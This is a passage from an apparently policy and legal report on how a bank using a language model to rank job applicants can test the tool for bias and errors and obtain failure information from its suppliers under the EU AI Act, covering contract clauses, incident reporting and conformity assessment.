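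In a paired test, the bank should send some CVs twice without changes, because a model can give different answers to the same request. Keita and colleagues included such a check. The bank should also record every comparison it makes, because with 36 comparisons at the 5% level, an unbiased model would still produce about two false alarms. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study by Vohra and Ravikiran, who fixed their plan in advance and changed only names in job applications, loan applications and medical cases. None of their 36 comparisons remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. The choice between rating and ranking candidates affected the results about as much as demographics did, so a bank that ranks people should test ranking.

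A paired test measures how the tool reacts to a cue, not how it treats real groups. If Greek applicants more often use two-column CVs, the date fault will hurt them even though the tool ignores their names. The bank would only see this by comparing real applicants, and that comparison does need the larger samples.

### Deciding what counts as a failure

A wrong ranking is harder to recognise than a wrong date because recruiters disagree about which candidate is better. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by building pairs of CVs in which one candidate is better by design. For 186 job advertisements, they used language models to write CVs that met every requirement. They then removed some required qualifications to make a weaker candidate, or added preferred ones to make a stronger candidate.

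Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, picked the better candidate in 96% of pairs. The researchers count choosing the weaker candidate and declining to choose as separate errors, which helps the bank because it can send pairs the model declined to judge to a human. They also reworded CVs without changing the qualifications and found that models still often preferred one version.

Employers can use the method with their own vacancies, and the bank could run it every month, since new vacancies produce CVs that cannot have been in the training data. But one real candidate is rarely better than another in every respect, and the researchers present a high score as necessary but not sufficient. A tool that fails on these easy pairs is unfit for harder ones, but passing doesn't show that it can weigh a better degree against five more years of experience.

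### Whether a recruiter would notice

An error that recruiters miss can keep someone from getting a job, while one they catch takes only a few minutes to deal with. The evidence on how many they catch is mixed. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), participants chose White and non-White candidates equally often when they had no AI recommendations or unbiased ones, but they often followed biased recommendations. Hiring experience made no difference, and even participants who thought the recommendations were poor were sometimes swayed by them.

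The participants had four minutes to pick three of five candidates with CVs of similar quality, so they had little reason to reject a recommendation. They might have been better at spotting an obvious mistake.

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) reports a more hopeful result, in which oversight by recruiters removed much of the unfairness in an AI's recommendations but not all of it. On the paper's measure of gender fairness, the recommendations scored at most 0.699 on their own and 0.791 after recruiters had chosen among them. Recruiters who searched without using the recommendations scored 0.813.

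Neither study shows what the bank's own recruiters would catch, so the record includes a trial with planted errors. The recruiters caught 6 of 40, a small sample that is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 7% to 29%. Even at 29%, recruiters would miss most of these errors, so the bank can't count their review as an effective safeguard.

### Who can supply each part

No single company can complete the failure record well. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) divides information gathered after release into data on how companies build models into products, data on how people use those products, and reports of harm. Different companies hold each kind. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that each company monitors failures using the operational data it can see.

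| Part | Model provider | System provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure mode | Red-team results, complaints from many customers | Errors in tests on real documents | Odd results, complaints from applicants |
| Triggering conditions | Comparisons across versions and languages | Controlled changes to its own inputs | Circumstances of real errors |
| Frequency | Rates in its own tests | Rates in a sample of real inputs | Rates in use, where someone checks |
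| Severity | Harm that other customers have reported | Effect on scores and shortlists | Effect on people |
| Chance of notice | Little, without access to the reviewers | Trials with planted errors | Overrides, and errors found late |
| Configuration | Model version, and changes behind it | Instructions, settings, other software | Settings that staff have changed |
| Safeguards | Changes to the model, and fixes that worked elsewhere | Results before and after each change | Whether staff follow the procedure |

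Red-team results come from people who deliberately try to make a model fail. Complaints show the model provider that a fault exists, but they are a poor guide to how often it occurs. Thirty complaints about date errors could come from 1,000 CVs or from 10 million, and most people affected by an error never learn of it. The deployer's evidence is also incomplete, because it never sees how rejected candidates would have performed.

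Model providers reasonably object that they can't test every use. A company with 100,000 business customers cannot fill in a separate record for each, and *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) accepts that developers cannot find every critical flaw, particularly in uses they never considered. But the bank is asking mainly for faults the provider already knows about, and passing those on requires no new test. Ranking CVs is also not an obscure use, so a provider could test it once and send the results to every customer that does it.

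For everything else, the supplier can give deployers enough access to the exact model version, at a reasonable price, to run thousands of trials. That works for a large bank, but a company with 200 applicants a year would lack the CVs, statisticians and time. It could test the model on a few hundred pairs of invented CVs, though it would depend on its supplier or other customers to know which faults to look for.

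### What practitioners say they need

Suppliers might have the information but not write it down. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier et al., 2026) surveyed 50 people who publish models on Hugging Face and 95 who build software with them. Of the people building software, 42% listed performance that doesn't match the claims among their three main worries, and 32% listed incomplete or unclear documentation. Only 22% of the publishers said they fully documented more than 80% of their models.

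The publishers' reasons were mostly mundane:

| What prevents full documentation | Publishers who said "often" or "always" |
|---|---|
| Lack of time | 64% |
| Technical complexity | 39% |
| No clear standard for what to include | 28% |
| Little demand for detail | 28% |
| Proprietary details about the data | 13% |
| Competition | 13% |

When users found gaps, they searched other sites, ran their own small tests or switched to another model. They named a compulsory template as one of the most useful improvements. The two groups expected to find 16 of the survey's 20 kinds of information in different places, so some of what users thought was missing may only have been hard to find.

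These answers come from people who chose to publish their models, and a company that sells access to a closed model may care much more about secrecy. Only about one in 14 of the invited publishers and one in 19 of the invited users took part. Still, the survey suggests that a short, standard form would get more information from willing suppliers than a general appeal for openness.

The form would need to include the right questions. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, 2025) compared ethical guidelines with current documentation, including ten model cards, and found that developers wrote mainly about capabilities and reliability and neglected fairness, explainability and users' autonomy. *RiskRAG* (2025) cites earlier research showing that the risk sections of model cards focus on technical limits of the data and the model. These findings suggest that suppliers are most likely to leave blank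 the entry on who is harmed.

### Passing failures on

If another bank found the date fault in March, this bank should not have to discover it again in November. To prevent this, the first bank must report the fault, the supplier confirm it, and the supplier or someone else warn the other customers. Makers of medical software already review lists of known anomalies in the components they use.

Most work so far has gone into the first step. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI problems, run by security agencies, public databases and developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. They distinguish a flaw, which may not have hurt anyone yet, from an incident, which has already caused harm. The date fault is a flaw when the bank finds it in a test and an incident when an applicant loses an interview because of it. Some of the systems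 accept only flaws or only incidents.

The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Developers said that to fix a problem they need to know the model, its version, the product or API the person used it through, and the location. Most forms had a field only for the model's name or left the other details to a free-text box. The researchers also found little sign that developers publish the reports or share them with competitors, even when other models could have the same fault.

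The FLARE-AI reporting system has up to 30 fields, six of them required, and can send one report to several developers and databases at once. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped shape it. Nobody yet knows whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes.

Warning other customers is harder. According to *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025), channels for disclosing flaws collect individual reports without combining them into an evaluation. If ten banks each report three misread dates, the supplier may treat them as ten small complaints and overlook a pattern affecting thousands of people. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) favours a system in which developers and their customers both report harmful events, and companies at every stage of the supply chain may receive summaries.

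The EU's system for reporting serious incidents is less useful to customers. Providers of high-risk systems must report these incidents to national authorities (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025), but a second bank using the same model could easily hear nothing. If someone catches a fault before it does serious harm, even the authorities may never learn of it.

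### Attackers, trade secrets and false comfort

Longpre and colleagues warn that collecting unfixed flaws in one place would attract attackers. The risk of sharing a failure widely depends on the fault. The supplier can describe the date fault to anyone, because no applicant gains from having their experience undercounted. But applicants could cheat if they had a record of the exact hidden text that pushes a CV to the top of the list.

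For faults like that, the supplier can tell customers in confidence and publish the details only after a fix, as software companies have long done with security flaws. This works less well when 100,000 customers need the warning, because one of them will probably leak it and some weaknesses of language models have no quick fix. The supplier could instead leave out the exact text of the attack, but then the bank can't check whether its own filter stops it. It would be better for the supplier to run the attack against the bank's tool and send the bank the results.

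Trade secrets are a weaker reason to withhold failure records, because these records describe behaviour that any customer could observe with enough tests. Punzi and colleagues accept that some limits on disclosure may be proportionate, but point out that each limit leaves the system provider with less evidence of compliance.

Confidential disclosure helps here too, provided the bank may still use what it learns. If its compliance team knows about a fault but can't mention it in the recruiters' instructions, the recruiters will keep missing it. Confidentiality also does little to reduce embarrassment, because a supplier that admits to a 12% failure rate looks worse to customers than a rival that never ran the test, and they may well choose the rival. If suppliers all ran the same tests for common uses, honesty would put them at less of a disadvantage.

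Customers may also read too much into a good record. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026) describes cancer doctors on its own research team who trusted AI models because the models had been "rigorously validated on large datasets from multiple international centers". The paper presents this as over-reliance, though it is only an anecdote and such validation is a sensible reason for trust. A bank could over-rely on a failure record in the same way, because a list of five known faults, with percentages and intervals, looks complete even when nobody has searched for others.

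The bank can reduce this danger by listing what nobody has tested and by treating the record as out of date whenever the model, the instructions or the other software changes. Recruiters might not take notice, so after telling them about the date fault, the bank should plant another 40 errors and count how many they catch.

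## Legal duties and contracts for obtaining the missing information

The supplier may already have evidence that the bank would otherwise spend months collecting. Article 53 of the AI Act entitles the bank to a general description of the model, and the Code of Practice lets it ask for more. Article 25 covers the supplier's help with a particular customer's high-risk system, so it is a better legal basis for asking about misread dates in CVs. In July 2026 the EU made Article 25 more specific and added fines for breaching it. The bank still needs a contract, because Article 25 does not set how many tests the bank may run, how soon the supplier must report a fault, or what happens if the two companies cannot agree.

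### Two duties to help

Paragraph 2 applies when one company becomes the provider of another company's AI system, for example by giving it a new, high-risk purpose. The initial provider must then cooperate closely with the new one. In the European Commission's consolidated text, this help includes, where relevant:

- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance
- information about "known limitations and failure modes"
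- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

The earlier wording required "necessary information" and reasonably expected access but did not mention failure modes. An initial provider that knows its system undercounts experience in two-column CVs can no longer easily argue that describing the architecture was enough. But it has to disclose only what it knows, so the right to access for testing may be more useful to the new provider than the right to information.

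Paragraph 4 applies to any high-risk system that contains something from another company. The system provider and the supplier must specify, in a written agreement, the information, capabilities, technical access and other help that the system provider needs to comply fully with the Act. In July the legislators added "AI model" to the list of things a company might supply. The paragraph probably covered models already, because its exemption for open-source components expressly excludes general-purpose models, but suppliers can no longer dispute this. The bank buys access to a bare model, so it must rely on paragraph 4.

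The European Union's amending regulation also makes breaches of both duties subject to fines under Article 99(4). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a supplier with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €300 million. For small and medium-sized companies, and now also for the somewhat larger "small mid-caps", the maximum is the lower of the two figures, so a start-up with a turnover of €20 million would pay at most €600,000.

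Paragraph 4 binds both companies, so an authority could also fine the bank for using a model without a proper agreement, even if the supplier refused to sign. The bank cannot use the agreement to pass on its responsibility for the hiring tool.

### A wider duty that the legislators dropped

No recital in the amending regulation explains the changes to Article 25, but an earlier draft helps to interpret them. According to Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the European Commission published its proposal on 19 November 2025. That proposal left Article 25(2) alone. Committees of the European Parliament then proposed a new version, which would have given the bank a direct claim against its model provider:

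| | Committees' version | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Who must help under paragraph 2 | The initial provider of the system, and providers of general-purpose models built into high-risk systems | The initial provider of the system |
| Information about faults | Known limitations and failure modes that could affect high-risk applications | Known limitations and failure modes, where relevant |
| Access | Reasonable technical access for testing and validation | Targeted technical access, including for testing and validation |
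| Paragraph 4 | Unchanged | Names AI models |

The full Parliament adopted its amendments to the proposal by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. It then negotiated with the Council, which represents the member states. The final text looks like a compromise that spares model providers the detailed list in paragraph 2 but expressly brings them under the written agreement in paragraph 4.

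A model provider could argue from this history that it doesn't owe its customers a list of failure modes, because the legislators considered such a duty and left it out. The bank could reply that paragraph 4 separately requires the agreement to enable the bank to comply fully, and that it must know about known faults to deal with known risks, as Article 9 requires. It would also be odd if a supplier had to disclose a fault in a system but not the same fault in the model inside it. The bank has the better argument on known faults. The model provider has more latitude on test access, since paragraph 4 leaves the amount and terms to the two companies.

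### Where the duties run out

For the uses in Annex III, the duties in Article 25 begin with the other high-risk rules on 2 December 2027. The bank should have finished its conformity assessment by that date, so it needs the supplier's information well before it can demand it under Article 25(4). Until then, it has to rely on Article 53, the Code's 14-day promise and whatever it can negotiate. A contract signed before the rules start may still be running when they do, so it should include a promise to align its terms with Article 25 by that date.

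If the bank puts its tool into service early enough to avoid the high-risk rules for now, it might weaken its claim on the supplier. The supplier could argue that the bank has no high-risk obligations and so needs no help meeting them.

Whether the supplier provides a model or a system also affects what the bank can demand. Many suppliers' APIs add functions to the model, such as filtering answers, searching the web or reading uploaded files. A customer might therefore argue that it bought a system and is entitled to everything in paragraph 2. No court has decided how much a supplier must add for this argument to succeed.

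Paragraph 4 has no default terms, sets no deadline for reaching an agreement, and names nobody to settle disputes about the agreement's contents. An agreement that promised only "reasonable assistance" would probably fall short, because the paragraph requires the two companies to specify the help. But the supplier does not have to do business with the bank, so it can refuse to sell to it for this use if the bank asks for too much.

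Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, warns that suppliers may withhold their products from high-risk uses if the duties seem excessive or uncertain. He thinks this would be especially harmful in fields such as medicine, where AI could do a lot of good. He also sees an incentive for suppliers to cooperate, since companies that build high-risk systems have good reason to choose suppliers that support their compliance.

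### When the supplier rules out high-risk uses

Paragraph 2 does not apply to a seller that has clearly ruled out high-risk uses, usually in its usage policy or terms of service. The European Commission's draft guidelines on classification require such exclusions to be clear, concrete and coherent across all the seller's materials. The Commission opened a consultation on the draft on 19 May 2026 (Duball, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*).

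The guidelines were written to classify systems, but they also affect who owes help to whom. Suppose the bank buys a complete AI system, builds its hiring tool on it and puts the tool into service under the bank's own name:

| The seller's position on hiring | Is the seller's system high-risk under the draft? | Help for the bank under paragraph 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Advertises the system for almost any task and excludes nothing | Yes | Yes, because the bank has put its name on a high-risk system |
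| Forbids hiring in its terms but shows CV ranking in its advertising | Yes | Probably, because the exclusion is not clear |
| Allows hiring if a person reviews each result | Probably, because a condition is not an exclusion | Yes |
| Excludes high-risk uses clearly in all its materials | No | No, and the bank is breaking the seller's terms |
| Sells the system only for reading invoices and does not mention high-risk uses | No | Yes, because the bank has changed the purpose |

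A seller that permits hiring tools on condition of human review, as in the third row, has accepted a high-risk use, even though the condition can look like a restriction on such use. A tool that ranks candidates for a recruiter is still high-risk. A seller also doesn't exclude hiring by telling customers to assess their own legal duties, as OpenAI does on its help page about the AI Act.

These rules concern systems. Paragraph 4 has no exception for a supplier that excludes high-risk uses, so read literally, it would require the provider of a bare model to make an agreement with the bank even if the provider's usage policy forbade hiring tools. Schnurr thinks that goes too far. He proposes letting suppliers exclude high-risk uses under paragraph 4 as well, by saying so clearly in their terms. He thinks the exclusion should not count if the supplier has a contract concerning the high-risk system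 and its conduct shows that it knew of and accepted the use, for instance because it marketed the model for that purpose.

This is a sensible compromise, though the Act does not contain it. It would also make the supplier's knowledge of the intended use important evidence. Before signing, the bank should tell the supplier in writing that it intends to rank job applicants, and keep the reply. If the supplier agrees to this use, it can't later rely on a general exclusion. If it refuses, the bank should choose another model, because otherwise it would get no help and the supplier would be entitled to cut off its access.

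The Commission may settle some of these questions. MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025) reports that in December 2025 the Commission planned to develop guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain during 2026. According to the May draft on classification, separate guidelines on Article 25 were still in preparation.

### What a supplier may keep secret

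Paragraph 5 of Article 25 protects intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, but it refers only to paragraphs 2 and 3, not to paragraph 4, which requires suppliers to share information. Paragraph 3 covers manufacturers of physical products and doesn't require anyone to disclose anything. The reference to paragraph 3 may well be a drafting mistake that the legislators did not correct when they rewrote paragraphs 2 and 4.

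The bank is unlikely to succeed if it argues that a supplier therefore has no trade-secret defence under paragraph 4. A court would probably read that paragraph in light of Recital 88, which calls for suppliers to share information without compromising their intellectual property or trade secrets. But a supplier can often share test results and still protect them through a confidentiality agreement.

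Schnurr suggests matching the method of disclosure to how sensitive the information is. Applied to the bank's request, his scheme might work like this:

| Method | Suitable information | What the bank can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Intended uses, main functions, the versions these apply to | Use it freely |
| Confidential exchange | Error rates on CVs, test methods, the date fault | Put it in the technical file and act on it |
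| Disclosure to a trusted outside tester | Unfixed security weaknesses, the exact text of an attack | Rely on the tester's findings |
| Disclosure to an authority | Internal procedures, sources of training data | Very little, unless the authority reports back |

The last method, sending information to an authority instead of the customer, protects the supplier best but is the least useful to the bank. The authority might be satisfied that the supplier had chosen its training data carefully, while the bank still had nothing to put in its file. Schnurr accepts that Article 25(4) provides no legal basis for this method. An outside tester is more useful, provided it reports results the bank can use, such as which attacks it tried, on which version, and how many succeeded, rather than only that it found no serious weakness.

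Schnurr also notes that suppliers may regard performance figures as commercially sensitive. The bank should object if a supplier withholds them for that reason, because the bank needs the figures to show that the tool's accuracy is appropriate under Article 15.

### Open models and long supply chains

Paragraph 4 exempts developers of open-source software components but not developers of open general-purpose models. This is hard to reconcile with Article 53, which exempts many of those model developers from providing documentation. Read literally, the Act excuses an open-model developer from sending the bank a standard file but requires it to negotiate a written agreement about the bank's hiring tool.

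The duty is hard to apply to open models because anyone can download one, and its developer may not know who has done so. The licence is a written document, but it usually offers no help with a particular high-risk system. Schnurr proposes that the duty should arise only when the supplier has a direct contract with the system provider concerning that system. A developer that only publishes an open model would then owe nothing under paragraph 4, but one that sold the bank a support contract for its hiring tool would have to help. If the bank chooses an open model, it should therefore consider paying for support, or plan to find the faults itself.

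Schnurr would apply the same condition to closed models, where it would have larger consequences. Many companies buy access to a model through a cloud company that hosts models from several developers, so the bank might have a contract with the cloud company and none with the model provider. Schnurr compares two ways for information to reach the bank. The bank could make an agreement with every supplier, however remote, or each company could make an agreement only with its immediate supplier and pass the information along.

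He prefers the chain because a company can't sign an agreement with a supplier it can't identify, and an AI agent that searches the web may use services whose owners don't know it exists. A chain also builds on contracts the companies already have. He finds some support in Recital 88, which refers to inputs "incorporated by the provider into the AI system".

A chain of contracts works only if every contract in it requires the information to be passed on. Paragraph 4 governs only the agreement between the system provider and its supplier, and Schnurr acknowledges that it largely leaves out suppliers further up. If the cloud company has no right to the model provider's test results, it has none to pass on. Chains are also slow. If a request went through three companies and each took 14 days to answer, the bank would wait six weeks. A rule that suppliers owe help only to their direct customers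 would limit how many companies could make demands on any one supplier. Microsoft, which hosts other companies' models in its cloud, was among the companies that gave support or input to the series in which the paper appeared.

Until official guidance exists, the bank should ask the cloud company to promise to obtain the same information from the model provider, and ask the model provider to confirm this in a short side letter.

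### Clauses the bank could propose

A supplier has to provide only what the bank needs for a specific obligation under the Act. Schnurr adds that the more a component shapes the system's risks, the more its buyer can reasonably ask. A language model that scores applicants is close to the top of that scale, while the software that opens PDF files is further down. The bank will have a stronger case if it links each clause to a requirement, as it did in its list of 13 questions. The periods and quantities below are suggestions for a customer of the bank's size:

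| Clause | What the supplier promises | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted use | It knows that the bank will use the named model version to rank about 20,000 job applicants a year, in listed languages, and it permits this | Article 25(4) |
| Failure reports | Within 30 days of signing, and every three months afterwards, it lists known faults that could affect this use, with their triggers, frequency and test methods. It marks each of the bank's questions "tested", "not tested" or "not known" | Article 9 |
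| Test access | The bank may send 20,000 test requests every three months to the exact version in use, at the normal price, including tests for bias and attacks on its own tool | Articles 9 and 15 |
| Change notices | It gives six months' notice before retiring a version and 30 days' notice of changes to filters or default settings, and keeps the old and new versions available together for three months | Articles 11 and 15 |
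| Incident notices | It warns the bank within three days of confirming a serious fault relevant to this use, including one found by another customer, and answers urgent questions within five days | Articles 72 and 73 |
| Logs | It states which records of the bank's requests it keeps and for how long, and releases them when the bank investigates a fault | Articles 12 and 19 |
| Audit support | It names a contact, answers questions from authorities and assessors, and lets an agreed outside tester check evidence that it will not show the bank | Articles 11 and 43 |
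| Confidentiality | It marks the particular facts that are secret. The bank may still use them to protect applicants, instruct recruiters and answer authorities | Articles 13 and 14 |
| Other suppliers | It obtains matching promises from any company whose model or service it passes on | Article 25(4) |
| Failure to deliver | If it can't supply an item, it tells the bank within 14 days and offers extra test access. If the gap prevents compliance, the bank may leave without a penalty | Article 25(4) |

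Scoring 300 CVs in each of ten languages five times, to see how much the scores vary, takes 15,000 requests. Out of 20,000, that would leave 5,000 for paired tests and for checking repairs. Without an express right to test, a limit on request numbers or a ban on probing the model's safeguards might prevent the bank from doing this work.

The supplier has to send notices of failures, changes and incidents unprompted, because the bank can't request a report on a fault it has never heard of. The bank has to ask for other facts, such as how the model handles a new type of job description, because only the bank knows it needs them. Schnurr recommends combining the two methods. He notes that sending unprompted notices requires the supplier to maintain a channel to every customer with a high-risk system, which is another reason to record the use in the contract.

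Suppliers' incident notices need short deadlines because the bank has its own deadline for reporting incidents. Under Article 73, a system provider must report a serious incident to the authority within 15 days of becoming aware of it, and sooner in the most serious cases. If a supplier took 14 days to answer a question, the bank would have one day left to write its report. After reporting, the provider must investigate the incident. Schnurr points out that Article 73 gives suppliers no separate duty to cooperate with the investigation, so the bank depends on Article 25(4) and its contract.

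In return, the bank should agree to report faults to the supplier in enough detail to reproduce them, since the supplier may need to warn others. It should also agree to keep its requests specific. Schnurr warns of a flood of broad or speculative requests, which would take a lot of work to answer and would delay the useful ones. If 1,000 of a supplier's 100,000 business customers each sent 13 questions, the supplier would have 13,000 answers to write. The supplier could reduce this work by attaching one standard annex on hiring to every contract for that use.

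### Customers with little bargaining power

A large bank may persuade a supplier to negotiate, but a recruitment firm with 12 employees will more likely have to accept standard online terms, even though it owes applicants much the same protection. Schnurr accepts that unequal power and knowledge may prevent companies from resolving every issue by agreement, and that voluntary cooperation may fail just after a serious incident, when the supplier has most to lose by being frank. He suggests that guidance, and sometimes mechanisms beyond voluntary contracts, may be needed as a backstop.

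Fines help small firms somewhat, because the supplier's duty does not depend on the customer's size. But a supplier can meet that duty with terms it wrote itself, and a small firm may lack the expertise to see what those terms leave out.

Official model contract terms would be the simplest remedy. Article 25(4) allows the AI Office to develop and recommend voluntary terms for contracts between providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers, and requires it to publish any such terms free of charge. In June 2026, Schnurr was still proposing what they might contain. Under his proposal, the terms would set out the categories of information a supplier should share for each high-risk obligation and how to share it. He suggests starting from the Code's Model Documentation Form and adding what particular high-risk duties require. The July amendment added AI models to the duty itself but not to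 the sentence about model contract terms, which still mentions only "tools, services, components or processes". The AI Office can probably treat a model as a component, as the open-source exemption does.

The model contract terms would be voluntary, but a small firm could cite them as evidence of what a supplier can reasonably provide, and the supplier would have to explain why it offered less. The terms would help most if they included figures, such as a deadline in days for incident notices. If a clause only required notice "without undue delay", the weaker company would have to argue about what that meant after the damage was done.

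Public bodies already have something similar in the EU's model contractual clauses for public buyers of AI, updated in March 2025, which include a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. A city council could use them when it buys a hiring tool. The clauses would bind the tool's vendor, but the vendor would then need matching promises from the model provider and might not get them. A private company can borrow from the clauses too, but if it were buying access to a model, it would have to adapt them because they were written for buying a finished system.

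### Where to complain

If the supplier refuses to help, the right place to complain depends on which duty it has broken:

| Problem | Where the bank can go | From when |
|---|---|---|
| The model provider's Article 53 documents are inadequate | AI Office | Now |
| A supplier of a bare model will not make a proper agreement under Article 25(4) | Probably the national market surveillance authority | 2 December 2027 |
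| A company that sells a general-purpose system built on its own model refuses help under Article 25(2) | Probably the AI Office | 2 December 2027 |
| The supplier breaks a promise in the contract | A court or arbitrator | When the contract takes effect |

The first route is Article 89 of the AI Act, which lets a company that builds on a general-purpose model complain to the AI Office about the model's provider. The complaint must set out the facts, the provisions at issue and the reasons for suspecting a breach. The European Commission can already fine model providers that breach their duties. A bank will have a much stronger complaint if it has sent a precise question, received no useful answer and kept the correspondence than if it objects to secrecy in general.

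The second and third routes are less certain. Article 85 allows anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act to complain to a market surveillance authority. The July amendments give the AI Office sole responsibility for most systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, and let it act on Article 85 complaints about them. But Article 25(4) is one of the rules on high-risk systems, and a national authority supervises the bank's hiring tool. If the supplier is in another country, that authority may need help to investigate it. The bank could reasonably send the same facts to both bodies, citing Article 53 to the AI Office and Article 25(4) to the national authority.

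Where the AI Office is responsible for a system, it can order a company to provide access to the system and explain it, inspect the company's premises and require it to keep documents. It can also make a company's promises legally binding. If the company doesn't obey, the AI Office can impose a penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay, or about €1.4 million a day for a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion.

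All of this takes time. When a national authority asks the AI Office to look into such a system, the AI Office has up to four months to reply whether it will act. The Act also gives the bank no express right to compensation, and any fine goes to public funds. The bank should therefore put the promises it most needs in the contract, with a right to end the contract if the supplier breaks them. If a customer can move its hiring tool to another model within a few weeks, threatening to leave also works sooner than a complaint, though the customer would have to repeat its tests on the new model.

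## How conformity assessment proceeds when information is missing

Suppose the bank's supplier answers eight of the 13 questions, marks three "not tested" and declines to answer two. The bank must still decide whether its hiring tool meets the AI Act's requirements, because the Act has no procedure for suspending an assessment until a supplier replies. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025) covers one exception. Under Article 46, an authority may allow a system into use before the assessment is complete for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life, but not to speed up recruitment.

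### Who checks the finished system

The route depends on what the system is for. The table combines the European Commission's *Article 43* with the European Union's July 2026 amendments, which rewrote the rules on regulated products:

| High-risk system | Example | Who carries out the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| A use in Annex III other than biometrics | The bank's hiring tool | The system provider alone |
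| Biometrics, if the provider fully applies harmonised standards or common specifications | Software that infers callers' emotions from their voices | The system provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| Biometrics in all other cases | The same software | A notified body |
| A regulated product | A medical device that suggests how much anaesthetic to give | Whoever the product's own safety law requires, often a notified body |

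Common specifications are technical rules that the European Commission can adopt if suitable standards are missing.

The bank assesses its own tool under a procedure called internal control. According to the website Standard Intelligence, Annex VI requires the bank, as the tool's provider, to verify that its quality management system meets Article 17, that the technical documentation shows compliance with the requirements, and that the design process and later monitoring match the documentation. The bank then signs the declaration of conformity.

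No outsider reads the file before the tool goes into use, so the bank's own compliance team has to judge whether the supplier provided enough information about the model, while the rest of the bank waits for the tool. A checklist may not help much. One of the Future of Privacy Forum's questions is whether the provider, here the bank, has drawn up technical documentation, and the bank could truthfully answer yes even if half the entries on the model read "supplier did not disclose". For each requirement, the compliance team should also ask what the bank is claiming and which evidence supports it.

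If the standards and common specifications are still missing on 2 December 2027, the maker of the emotion software will need a notified body to assess it, but the bank will still assess its hiring tool itself, without a standard or an outside check.

The Commission can change this under Article 43(6) by extending notified-body assessment to recruitment and the other listed uses. In deciding, it takes into account how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have the capacity. Capacity is a serious constraint. Legislators postponed the high-risk rules partly because of delays in setting up the assessment system.

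A national authority can examine the bank's file later. If it can't finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office to enforce access under Article 75(3), which the bank can't do. The AI Office must then supply what it considers relevant within 30 days. The authority could therefore get information that the supplier had refused to give the bank, but probably only after applicants had complained.

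For regulated products, the AI Act's requirements become part of the assessment under the product's own law. Some product laws let manufacturers avoid an outside assessment if they apply harmonised standards. A manufacturer of a high-risk AI product can use that option only if it also applies standards or common specifications covering all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The option is therefore of little use until those exist. Notified bodies that already assess such products may also assess the AI if their existing designation shows they meet certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

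### What a notified body can demand

Suppose a software company builds the emotion software on another company's general-purpose model and applies to a notified body. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the body examines the company's quality management system and technical documentation. It can also demand more:

- **Data:** full access to the training, validation and test data, where relevant and necessary for its task, including remotely through an API.
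- **Tests:** further evidence or tests from the applicant. If the applicant's tests don't satisfy the body, it must run adequate tests itself.
- **The model:** access to the trained model and its parameters, but only on a reasoned request, after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient, and subject to the law on intellectual property and trade secrets.

The software company can run more tests, but it doesn't have the model's training data or parameters. Annex VII is unclear about whether the model provider must hand them over. It requires "the provider", meaning the applicant, to supply further evidence, but on data and models it states only that the notified body "shall be granted" access. The notified body would have a weak argument that this covers whoever holds the material, because the annex describes a procedure between an applicant and the body it has chosen, and gives that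 body no power to order or penalise another company.

However, the body can refuse the certificate, and it must give detailed reasons if it does. The applicant can then show the refusal to its supplier and invoke the written agreement that Article 25(4) requires. If the training data is at fault, Annex VII requires retraining before a new application. A company that rents a closed model can't retrain it, so it would have to either persuade the supplier to retrain it or choose another model.

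A willing model provider could let the notified body examine the model on the provider's own servers under a confidentiality agreement, so the applicant would never see the parameters. The applicant should arrange this before it applies, because the body cannot compel the provider to give access later.

The assessors must also understand language models. Annex XIV, new in July 2026, lists codes for the types of system a notified body is competent to assess. The emotion software would need a body with code AIB 0203, for emotion recognition, and code AIH 0301, for generative AI, "including AI systems based on general-purpose AI models". Agentic AI appears under AIH 0401, which covers emerging technologies not covered by any other code, so the right code for an agent built on a language model is uncertain. The codes indicate a body's expertise and give it no extra rights against model providers.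 Recruitment systems have no code because notified bodies do not assess them.

If one corporate group makes both the model and the system, however, the July amendments make the AI Office responsible for any outside assessment the system needs before release. The Commission delegates the work to notified bodies, and the applicant pays for it. The rule excludes regulated products, critical infrastructure, and some systems used in policing, finance and the courts, so it applies mainly to biometric systems.

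For these systems the information gap largely disappears, because the applicant's own group holds the training data and the model. This gives large model providers a commercial advantage. If OpenAI or Google sold emotion software, either company could answer every question from the assessors, while an independent competitor using the same model might fail the assessment because it could not answer one.

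### What standards, documents and the Code can prove

A system provider that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption that it meets the requirements the standard covers. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) gives the position on 10 July 2026:

| Draft standard | Status |
|---|---|
| Quality management | Approved by the member states, awaiting publication |
| Risk management (prEN 18228) and cybersecurity (prEN 18282) | In public consultation until 30 July |
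| Logging (prEN 18229-1) | In public consultation until 20 August |
| Bias (prEN 18283) and data quality (prEN 18284) | With the European Commission, with consultation expected in September |

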